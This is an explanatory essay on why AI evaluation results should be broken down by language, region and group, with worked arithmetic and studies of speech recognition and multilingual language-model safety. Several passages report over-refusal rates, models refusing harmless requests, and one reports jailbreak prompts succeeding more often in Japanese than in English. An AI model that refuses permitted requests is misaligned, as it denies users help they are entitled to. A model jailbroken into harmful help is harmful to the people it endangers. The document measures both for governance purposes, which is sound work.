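# Disaggregated reporting of AI evaluation results as a governance requirement

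## What disaggregated reporting is and what a rule requiring it must decide

Disaggregated reporting means giving people outside the company that built an AI system separate test results for different languages, regions or groups of people, instead of the usual single overall score. Researchers have recommended it since at least 2018, and some developers do it by choice. A rule that asks only for "a breakdown" leaves open what to test, how precisely, and who can read the results, so companies could all comply and still tell the public very different amounts.

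### How a test becomes a score

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) describes the pattern that most AI evaluations follow. Someone assembles a set of tasks, often a standard set known as a benchmark, and each task contains many test cases. The system responds to every case. A marking rule scores each response, in the simplest version 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the evaluator averages the scores. A system that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right scores 90%.

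The marking rule matters because two fair summaries of a model's performance on the same benchmark can differ by several percentage points. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, has more than 48,000 marking criteria written by experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with its language model Claude Fable 5.1, reports that the model scored 66.7% on HealthBench, and 60% after a correction that penalises long answers.

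HealthBench combines several qualities, but many tests fall into one of two categories. An accuracy evaluation measures how often the system is right, as in GMMLU, a test of general knowledge in 42 languages on which Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0%. A safety evaluation measures how the system behaves when a bad response could hurt someone. In its main safety test, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the responses that did not help with the harm. The rate was 94.67% for the bare model and 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer service, where the model also receives standing instructions about safety. A model could score perfectly on such a test by refusing everything, so Anthropic also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and found none for the bare model and 0.34% on claude.ai.

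Good results in one family do not guarantee good results in the other. A model may answer medical questions well in Hindi, yet users may still be able to get dangerous advice from it more easily in Hindi than in English.

### Testing by group and telling someone about it

A disaggregated evaluation measures performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need with a test of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong scores 90% overall.

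Their definition covers both assessing the groups separately and reporting the results. A regulator does better to keep the two apart, since a developer can do the first without the second. Barocas and colleagues note that development teams who test their own systems by group often disclose nothing about it. Developers also commonly disclose the testing but publish only a combined result. Anthropic's card gives its GMMLU result as an average over 42 languages, which range from French and German to low-resource languages such as Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, which have little digital text for training and testing. The main safety table likewise merges its seven languages into one rate. A Yoruba speaker can learn from the card that the test included Yoruba, but not how well the model did in it. Anthropic had to mark the answers in each language before it could average them, so the separate figures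 would presumably have taken little extra work to produce.

### Model cards and the 2023 proposal

The best-known template for publishing such figures is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, test data and measured performance. They wanted results broken down by group and by intersectional group (one defined by two or more traits), with confidence intervals, which show how precisely a test has measured a rate. They had a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration has required since 1998 that clinical trial results be split by traits such as age, race and gender.

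Their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs shows why they asked for so much detail. Among the faces the program labelled as smiling, the share of mistakes was much higher for older men than for other groups. The program also missed men's smiles more often than women's. A card with only one measure, or with results broken down only by gender, would have left out one of these findings. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card is only as reliable as the person who fills it in, and they doubted that cards could soon be standardised well enough to prevent misleading ones.

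Burnell and colleagues extended the idea beyond groups of people to any feature of the test cases that might affect performance. They asked for breakdowns by these features "instead of, or alongside" overall scores, and for benchmarks that label the features in advance. Their more radical request was that developers release the result for every test case, so that outsiders could compute breakdowns the developer had not thought of or had not cared to publish. They acknowledged that labelling cases takes a lot of work and that small subsets of the data can show differences that are due to chance. They addressed the paper largely to journals, funders and companies, though Burnell (2023), in a plain-language summary with the same title, also recommended that regulators and industry bodies write policies on sharing results.

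Developers have done little disaggregated reporting voluntarily. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Each was scored for detail from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including unequal performance across groups. A 1 meant a vague mention, and a 2 meant concrete results with little explanation of method. Developers averaged 0.77 over all topics and outsiders 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from the method, because the team found outside work by searching for each topic and would rarely have included a source with nothing on it. But the developers' scores are low even without the comparison. On unequal performance, Google averaged 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67, while Cohere, a smaller company, averaged 2.0.

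These scores don't distinguish developers that ran no test from those that ran one and kept the results private. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues with ten people at model developers offer limited evidence on this. One interviewee, from a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." If that is typical, a rule that only required developers to publish existing results would miss much of the problem, and regulators would have to require the testing as well.

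### The choices inside a disaggregated evaluation

Barocas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, grouped the decisions behind a disaggregated evaluation under the headings why, who, when, what, where and how. They used face-analysis software as their main example, but the same choices apply to other systems.

"Why" refers to the evaluator's goal, which may be to show that a gap exists or to find its cause. The evaluator may be concerned with people the system has already affected or with everyone it might affect later. "Who" covers both the tester and the groups tested. Developers know their systems and can examine the parts, while outsiders tend to be more credible but usually see only inputs and outputs. The choice of tester also affects "when" testing happens, because outsiders mostly test products already on sale, while a developer can test before release, when a bad result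 could still stop it.

"What" refers to whether the evaluator tests a whole system or one component, which can change the results substantially. Software that identifies faces works only on faces that an earlier program has detected. If the evaluator tests it only on detected faces, the results leave out everyone the detector missed. "Where" refers to whether the test takes place in a laboratory or in actual use, where the lighting may be bad and human operators may overrule the machine.

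"How" covers the test data, the measures, the statistics, the degree of openness and even the arithmetic used to compare groups. Barocas and colleagues imagine a system that wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. Reporting this as a gap of nine percentage points leaves a rather different impression from reporting it as a tenfold difference. They also cite advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to report error rates instead of success rates, because readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. In Anthropic's safety test, the difference between the bare model's 94.67% and claude.ai's 99.53% looks modest, yet the bare model's harmful response rate was about eleven times as high.

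The choice under "why" between an exploratory and a confirmatory evaluation limits what a regulator can do with the results. In an exploratory evaluation, the designers look for differences between groups without choosing a particular one to test beforehand. A confirmatory evaluation starts from a stated claim, for instance that a chatbot gives harmful answers more often in Hindi than in English, and its designers must do the difficult work of ruling out other explanations for whatever they find. When NIST tested face recognition software in 2019, the software more often failed to match photographs of the same person for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST cautioned in its report that the cause might be the time elapsed between the paired photographs, which differed between the groups.

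Language tests have the same difficulty. If the Hindi questions come from real patients and the English ones from a textbook, a gap between the scores may have nothing to do with language. An evaluator can translate one set of questions into both languages, which holds the content constant but leaves out questions that only Hindi speakers ask. Barocas and colleagues prefer to vary the other factors systematically within each group, which takes far more data. They conclude that confirmatory tests are most feasible for a few prominent groups, and that most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best read as exploratory.

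A rule that requires only a table of results by group will therefore tend to produce exploratory evidence. A regulator can use that evidence to decide where to investigate, but it seems too weak to support a fine or a ban. A rule that penalizes gaps between groups would have to specify confirmatory tests, which would limit it to a short list of groups.

### What a mandate has to settle

A company that tests its own product can make all these choices itself, but a legislator has to fix some of them in the rule, and the company will decide whatever the rule leaves open. At a minimum, the rule must specify which systems it covers, which groups and measures the results must include, how precise the results must be, who runs the tests, and who sees the results.

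A company might offer a health chatbot in English, Spanish, Hindi and Yoruba, and two rules might both "require results broken down by group".

| Decision | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The language model underneath the chatbot | The chatbot as patients use it |
| Groups | Four languages | Four languages, each split into three age bands |
| Measures | Share of medical questions answered correctly | Harmful response rate and over-refusal |
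| Precision | No requirement | 95% confidence interval of at most two percentage points either side |
| Tester | The company, with its own questions | An independent body, with questions new to the company |
| Audience | The regulator, on request | The public |

The company could satisfy Rule A by asking 100 questions in each language and keeping a table of four percentages on file. Rule B creates twelve groups. If the true harmful response rate is around 5%, the company needs roughly 460 harmful requests per group to meet the precision requirement, or about 5,500 in all, plus a separate set of harmless requests to measure over-refusal. People have to write all of these requests, in Yoruba as well as English, and competent reviewers have to judge the answers.

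A chatbot that answers 90% of medical questions correctly in every language would look fine under Rule A, even if it gave older Yoruba speakers dangerous advice about doses. But Rule A is cheap, and it would expose a product that barely works in Yoruba. Rule B could miss that product, because a chatbot that gives useless but harmless answers does well on both of Rule B's measures.

The row on systems also raises the question of who is responsible. The EU's AI Act, for example, distinguishes the provider, which develops and markets a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The provider of a language model may not know that a clinic has built a chatbot on it for Yoruba speakers, and the clinic may have no means of testing the model. A mandate has to assign the duty to one of them or divide it between them. The claude.ai results suggest that this matters in practice, since the same model behaved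 much more safely with one company's instructions than without them.

Legislators cannot yet leave the technical rows to an established standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice inviting comments until March 2026 on draft guidance for testing language models, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and the guidance is voluntary. A mandate can, however, require companies to explain their choices. Model cards are already meant to list the factors likely to affect performance alongside those actually tested, and to explain any difference. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) goes further with nine disclosures for audit reports, covering what the auditor compared, what a reader should compare it against, and who is harmed by the errors. The paper bases its case for them on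 examples in which the published rate supported one conclusion, but the audit had also computed and left out a figure that supported the opposite one. Each of those audits would have complied with a rule that required only the published rate.

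## What an overall score can conceal

An overall score is an average of the groups' scores in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the test cases. For a test with two groups, A and B:

overall score = (share of A × score of A) + (share of B × score of B)

The overall score is the sum of each group's score multiplied by its share of the test cases. In the 90/10 example from Barocas and colleagues, the sum is (0.9 × 100%) + (0.1 × 0%) = 90%. The system fails on every case from group B, but this lowers the overall score by only ten points because group B supplied a tenth of the cases.

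### The worst result behind a good score

Anyone who knows the overall score and a group's share of the cases can work out the worst result that group could have had. The sum is easier with error rates. Let E be the overall error rate, w the group's share, e the group's error rate and r the error rate on all the other cases. Then:

E = (w × e) + ((1 − w) × r)

For a fixed E, e is largest when r is zero, meaning every mistake fell on this group. In that case, e = E / w. If E / w is more than 100%, the system could have failed on every case in the group. The table shows the highest possible error rate for groups of different sizes.

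| Group's share of cases | Overall score 90% | Overall score 95% | Overall score 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model can score 99% overall and still fail every case from a group that makes up 1% of the test. Anthropic published an average score of 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 across 42 languages, which is an error rate of 6%. If each language counts equally, the model could have failed every question in two languages and half the questions in a third. This is unlikely, but it is consistent with the average.

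Small subgroups are common in speech recognition data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give the example of VoxPopuli, a speech dataset in which accented English makes up 29 of about 1,800 transcribed hours. If a developer reports one accuracy figure for the whole dataset, errors on half the words in those 29 hours would lower that figure by less than one percentage point.

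### How the mix of cases can reverse a ranking

Suppose one company tests system A on questions that are 90% English and 10% Swahili. The system scores 95% in English and 70% in Swahili, so its overall score is 92.5%. Another company tests system B on an even mix of the two languages. It scores 96% in English and 75% in Swahili, so its overall score is 85.5%. System B does better in both languages, but its overall score is seven points lower because more of its questions were in Swahili.

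This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because the two companies used different weights. On A's mix, system B would have scored 93.9%, and on B's mix, system A would have scored 82.5%. If both companies use the same mix, a system that is better in every group will always have the higher overall score. To compare companies, a regulator therefore needs either a common mix or the group scores, which it can average using its own weights. Publishing only overall scores would also discourage companies from testing Swahili thoroughly, since the company that did so looks worse.

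Testing two systems on the same mix of people does not settle which is better if each works better for some of them. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compared nine speech recognisers that anyone can run, including the small, medium and large versions of OpenAI's Whisper. Speech recognisers are usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number the speaker actually said. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, the large version of Whisper had an error rate of 11.0% and the medium version 12.6%. For speakers with Indian accents the order was reversed, with 19.0% for the large version and 13.2% for the medium one.

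Only 511 of the roughly 16,400 recordings had Indian accents, so they barely affected the overall result. For US accents the rates were 7.5% and 8.8%. In a test with only these two accents, the medium version would come out ahead if Indian-accented speech made up more than about 18% of the words. The published ranking would suit a company whose customers are mostly American, but a call centre in Mumbai that relied on it would buy the model that is less accurate for its callers.

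### Opposite errors in one safety score

A safety evaluation has to count both harmful responses and over-refusals, and a single score treats these opposite faults as interchangeable. For example, an evaluator might send a chatbot 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones in each of two languages. In Hindi, the chatbot might answer 100 of the harmful requests and refuse none of the harmless ones, while in Yoruba it might answer none of the harmful requests and refuse 100 of the harmless ones. It would have responded properly to 90% of the requests in each language, so a table of safety scores by language would show no gap, even though Hindi speakers could get dangerous help and Yoruba speakers would often be refused ordinary help.

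If the evaluator reports only how often the chatbot refuses, the two kinds of error can cancel out. A perfect chatbot would refuse only the 500 harmful requests out of the 1,000. One that answers 100 harmful requests and refuses 100 harmless ones also refuses 500. A breakdown by language helps only if it gives the harmful response rate and the over-refusal rate separately for each language.

In speech recognition, an overall error rate can hide errors that move in opposite directions. Ginjala and colleagues found that, on Indian-accented speech, Whisper's large version replaced fewer words with wrong ones than its small version did (8.3% against 12.9%) but added far more words that nobody had spoken (9.6% against 3.2%). The word error rate, which counts both kinds of error, was similar, at 19.0% for the large version and 17.6% for the small one. Most of the added words were repetitions or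 grammatical filler, but about 9% of them changed the meaning. In one recording, a remark about growing sea monkeys became a suggestion to go and see what happens. Fluent inventions like this are harder for a reader to notice than garbled words, which are usually easy to spot.

### Groups inside groups

A group's score is itself an average, so a breakdown by one trait can hide differences just as an overall score can. Suppose a system is tested on equal numbers of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. If it errs on 20% of the darker-skinned women and 20% of the lighter-skinned men but never on the other two groups, separate breakdowns by gender and skin tone would show the same 10% error rate for women, men, darker-skinned people and lighter-skinned people.

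The best-known real case is less extreme. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Existing collections of faces contained few darker-skinned women, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the near-equal numbers of men and women in their parliaments and for the contrast in skin tone. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types on a six-point scale, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker". They ran the tests in April and May 2017 and obtained these error rates:

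| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

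Darker-skinned women appeared in 21.3% of the photographs but accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's errors. The Face++ column shows that a breakdown by one trait can also obscure who is affected. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned faces, but nearly all of those errors were on women. It did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. On these, Microsoft's program made no mistakes with lighter-skinned people or with men, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Differences between the countries' photographs therefore cannot explain the whole gap, although the researchers allowed that something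 associated with skin tone, such as facial shape or styles of dress and grooming, might be part of the cause. The figures describe products from 2017, and the companies later worked on these gaps.

A hidden second trait can produce a misleading breakdown. On Fair-Speech, a dataset of people in the United States reading the same sentences, Ginjala and colleagues found that the large version of Whisper made more errors with native speakers of English (8.2%) than with native speakers of Mandarin (3.8%). They attribute this to the dataset's native English speakers being disproportionately Black and Native American, two groups for whom Whisper performed poorly. A regulator who saw only the breakdown by first language might conclude that the model needed more training on native English.

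### Speech recognition in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), established that speech recognition has a racial gap. The researchers cut recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in five places in the United States into short clips. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by clip length and the speaker's age and gender, then ran them all through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple the highest, at 45% and 23%.

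As in the face study, the combined groups differed more than either trait alone would suggest. The average word error rate was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The averages also understated how often the software was useless. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' clips were unusable, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. The share was about fourteen times as high for Black speakers, although their average error rate was less than twice as high.

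The Black and white speakers came from different cities, so region could have contributed to the gap in error rates. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, had error rates close to those of white Californians, and they used fewer features of African American Vernacular English than the Black speakers elsewhere. The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues compared identical short phrases spoken by both groups, which suggests that pronunciation, rather than vocabulary or grammar, caused it.

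*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports results collected in 2022 from 16 people reading word lists in Washington State. IBM's speech recogniser had a 21% error rate for both Black and white speakers, but 35% for Mexican American speakers. With four people in each group, the figures are too uncertain to tell us much about IBM's recogniser, but they show how a Black–white comparison could find no difference while a third group had a much higher error rate.

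### Where the gaps stand now

Speech recognisers now make few mistakes on clear, standard English. All nine models that Ginjala and colleagues tested had error rates between 1.5% and 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark. But on Fair-Speech, all nine did worst with Black speakers. The most accurate, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 4.7% of words wrong overall, 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

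That error rate is much lower than in 2020, but the ratio is larger, about three to one instead of nearly two to one. The two figures do not show a trend, because one comes from free conversation and the other from short prompts that people read into their phones. The ratio is also a poor guide by itself. Wav2Vec2, an older model, had the smallest relative gap of the nine but got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. A rule that rewarded small relative gaps would favour it over Qwen3, which is more accurate for every group. Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative gap.

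The large version of Whisper had error rates of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, and it was the only model whose confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped. On Common Voice, its error rate was 11.1% for both men and women. A company could truthfully publish both comparisons and leave out accent, even though the model's error rate ranged from 3.6% for Canadian accents to 19.0% for Indian accents.

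Metzger and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on change over time. They ran 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of accented English that none of the developers had used for testing. In each set they measured the gap in error rate between a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) and the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap across the 16 systems ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish speakers to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the set with the Irish speakers, it widened again with each of the last three releases, and for Meta's Omnilingual model of November 2025 it was back at the average for the whole period.

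This method is deliberately strict, since it follows the worst-served accent in each set. The systems also come from developers with different aims, and some accepted losses elsewhere in order to cover more languages. Metzger and colleagues give this as part of their explanation for the lack of progress. Developers always test mainstream American English, so they notice when a new model gets worse at it. Losses on other accents can go unnoticed, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took any account of accent. Some of these losses were large. For speakers from Uganda with a Nkore accent, the error rate on one set rose by 65 points from one system to the next in 2023.

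Other 2026 studies mostly found similar gaps. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that slimmed-down versions of Whisper had the highest error rate for Black speakers, whatever the model's size and however much had been removed. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which covered English and Chinese, found that current recognisers still do worse on the speech of children and older adults. By contrast, *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that two models which process speech directly, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed every accent tested about equally well, with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. This result shows that a gap is not inevitable, but the voices were synthetic and probably varied less than those of real speakers, so it is weak evidence that these models would serve real speakers equally.

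The conditions of a test can hide differences as effectively as its choice of speakers. In November 2026, *Beyond Word Error Rate* compared commercial dictation services and found that Zoom and GPT-Live had similar error rates on quiet English, at 7.4% and 7.3%. When people whispered, Zoom's error rate was 34.7% and GPT-Live's was 8.8%. Conditions can also affect some groups more than others. Ginjala and colleagues found that moderate background noise raised Qwen3's error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3% but did not raise it for Canadian accents. A breakdown by accent in a quiet room would have understated the gap between the two groups in noise.

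### Speech recognition in medicine

These errors matter more when a recogniser supplies the text for a medical record. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) studied conversations between nurses and home-care patients. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that, in their study, Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Those results predate current products, but both rates are far higher than any the newer models produce on short prompts, so tests on clean recordings may be a poor guide to performance in a patient's home.

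Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *Beyond Time Saved*, an October 2026 article on how to evaluate them, reports that most published evaluations covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations. In Singapore, patients and their families routinely switch between English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese, and a scribe has to work out who is speaking as well as what they said. A requirement to break down existing results would do little for these patients, because most of the tests included few or none of them.

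### Accurate at the wrong task

Every figure so far depends on what the evaluator counts as a correct answer, and even in speech recognition this involves a choice. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services on people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In transcripts from October 2023, error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. But the exact rates depend on whether a correct transcript includes every "um", false start and repeated word, which some services remove automatically and others keep. Mei and colleagues recommend that auditors ask people who speak this way which version they consider right, and report results under several definitions.

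Breaking down a system's accuracy by group may not reveal the problem when the system's target is itself unfair to a group. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for a programme of extra care, which was meant for those with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a poor measure of need when some patients receive less care than others with the same illnesses.

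A health system might spend $10,000 a year on a white patient and $7,000 on an equally ill Black patient, who gets less treatment. Suppose the algorithm predicts both sums exactly, and the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000. The white patient gets in and the Black patient does not. If the developer reports the algorithm's accuracy at predicting cost separately for Black and white patients, the results show no errors in either group.

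Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with the patients' health. According to Barocas and colleagues, Black and white patients in comparable health received different risk scores, which led to a large disparity in who was identified for the programme. That comparison was still a disaggregated evaluation, but it measured the algorithm against the programme's purpose instead of the target its developers had trained it to predict. A rule that requires "accuracy by group" would let the developer measure accuracy against the training target. To catch this kind of fault, a regulator would have to name the outcome that matters, here the need for care, and require data on it. Such data may be harder to get than costs, which are already in the billing records.

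## How language-model results differ by language and region

Language-model results are harder to compare across languages than those of a speech recogniser, whose transcript an evaluator can check against what the speaker said. To learn whether a chatbot is as safe in Telugu as in English, an evaluator needs Telugu requests that match the English ones, and a judge who can tell a dangerous Telugu answer from a harmless one. In recent tests, models were mostly a little less safe in other languages than in English, though some gaps were large and a few favoured the other language. It is often unclear how much of a gap comes from the model and how much from the test.

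### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports joint tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. Singapore led the work and ran the models.

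Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 concerned privacy, and violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 each. Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations. A third model judged every answer, human annotators reviewed its verdicts, and the human verdict counted where the two disagreed.

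Annotators called an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm, so both refusals and harmless advice could pass. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none trailed it by more than about 10 to 15 points. Mandarin and Japanese also scored below English, so the problem was not limited to low-resource languages. The choice of model could matter more than the language, since the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same type of harm in Kiswahili.

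A language's overall score can hide gaps in opposite directions. In French, both models scored within about one point of their English results overall, but 6 to 8 points higher on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points lower on the jailbreaking prompts. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, English answers were less acceptable than those in each model's best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The biggest gaps were in jailbreaking. The Japanese team reported that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

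The Cantonese and Farsi teams translated only some of the test prompts and left out the jailbreaking ones, on which the models did worst. An average for Cantonese would therefore look better than one for Japanese even if the models behaved identically in both. Vij and colleagues caution that they may have excluded languages with incomplete tests from the headline figures.

The rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the teams completed their testing by February 2025 and Google has since released Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The final results also come from a single run per language. The practical difficulties the teams recorded are likely to stay relevant for longer, because anyone who tests a newer model in ten languages will run into most of them.

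### English inside the multilingual average

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a safety benchmark released in July 2026, has results for more recent models. It covers 335 specific risks, taken mainly from laws and company policies. The published comparison used two harmful requests for each risk, one plain and one that opens with an appeal to authority, in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, for 670 prompts per language and 2,680 in all. A model judge scored each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive reply and 0 for full compliance.

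Two of the fourteen models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 both in English and across the four languages. The other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.12 lower. The four-language score includes the English prompts, so the gap between English and the other three languages is larger than these differences.

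Let E be the English score, N the average score in the other three languages and A the score for all four. Each language supplies a quarter of the prompts, so:

A = (E + 3N) / 4

E − N = 4/3 × (E − A)

The gap between English and the average of the other three languages is a third larger than the published loss. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a loss of 0.12 means a gap of 0.16. The last two columns of this table show the same calculation for each of the twelve models.

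| Model | English | All four languages | Other three languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
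| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.04 |

A company choosing between Google's two models on English results would pick Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.65 against 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Pro led by about 0.10 on average across Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. Flash's average may also hide a gap among those three languages. If Flash did as well in Spanish and Portuguese as in English, its Japanese score would have to be about 0.17 to produce that average.

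Filters on the companies' servers blocked every prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so their perfect scores don't measure how the models themselves behave in any language. For a user, a filter that blocks harmful requests in Portuguese is as good as a model that refuses them. But AIR-BENCH Live included no harmless requests, so its results don't show whether the filters also block ordinary questions, or do so more often in Japanese than in English.

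The scores are also not harmful response rates. A model scores 0.65 if it refuses 65% of requests and complies with the rest, but also if it refuses 30% and gives evasive replies to the other 70%. The three other languages all have plenty of digital text, so the small average gap is not evidence of a similarly small gap in Yoruba or Telugu.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Studies that measured both harmful answers and needless refusals found that models can fail in either direction outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) tested two small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in English and 11 other languages. Outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages. A rule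 that required reporting only harmful response rates would reveal Llama's weakness but not Qwen's.

The same study found larger differences in ability. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points in lower-resource languages and Qwen's by up to 15. Both are small models, and larger models may lose less accuracy.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Four open-weight models received 200 harmless requests in each of these languages and in English. Given an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, the models refused 6.9% of the requests in the Indian languages. Anthropic's combined figure across languages for claude.ai was 0.34%. The models and requests differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of language, but it shows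 that over-refusal can be common enough to matter.

Garg and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it gave no substantive help, even if it was polite and offered a safe alternative. This definition matters because refusals are worded differently across languages. In the joint exercise, the Farsi team found that English refusals often began with "I cannot", while Farsi ones tended to explain first or discuss something harmless instead. The judge model often failed to detect a Farsi refusal that didn't come at the start of the answer. An evaluator who counted refusals by their opening words would find fewer in Farsi, even if the model gave no more harmful help in Farsi than in English.

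### What developers publish

Developers have few tests to draw on in most languages. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets and covering 219 languages. They used a language model to extract details from each benchmark's documentation and checked the results by hand. They report that over a third of the languages appear in only one dataset, but their count of 48 out of 219 is 22%. On either figure, dozens of languages each depend on a single dataset, and a mistake in that dataset would spoil the only evidence for the language.

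The benchmarks also test less than the number of languages suggests. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, such as coding, mathematics and safety. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically have tests for one to three, often translation and classifying short texts. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe safety testing in low-resource languages as effectively nonexistent. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had evaluated a model in Quechua without having tested its safety in that language.

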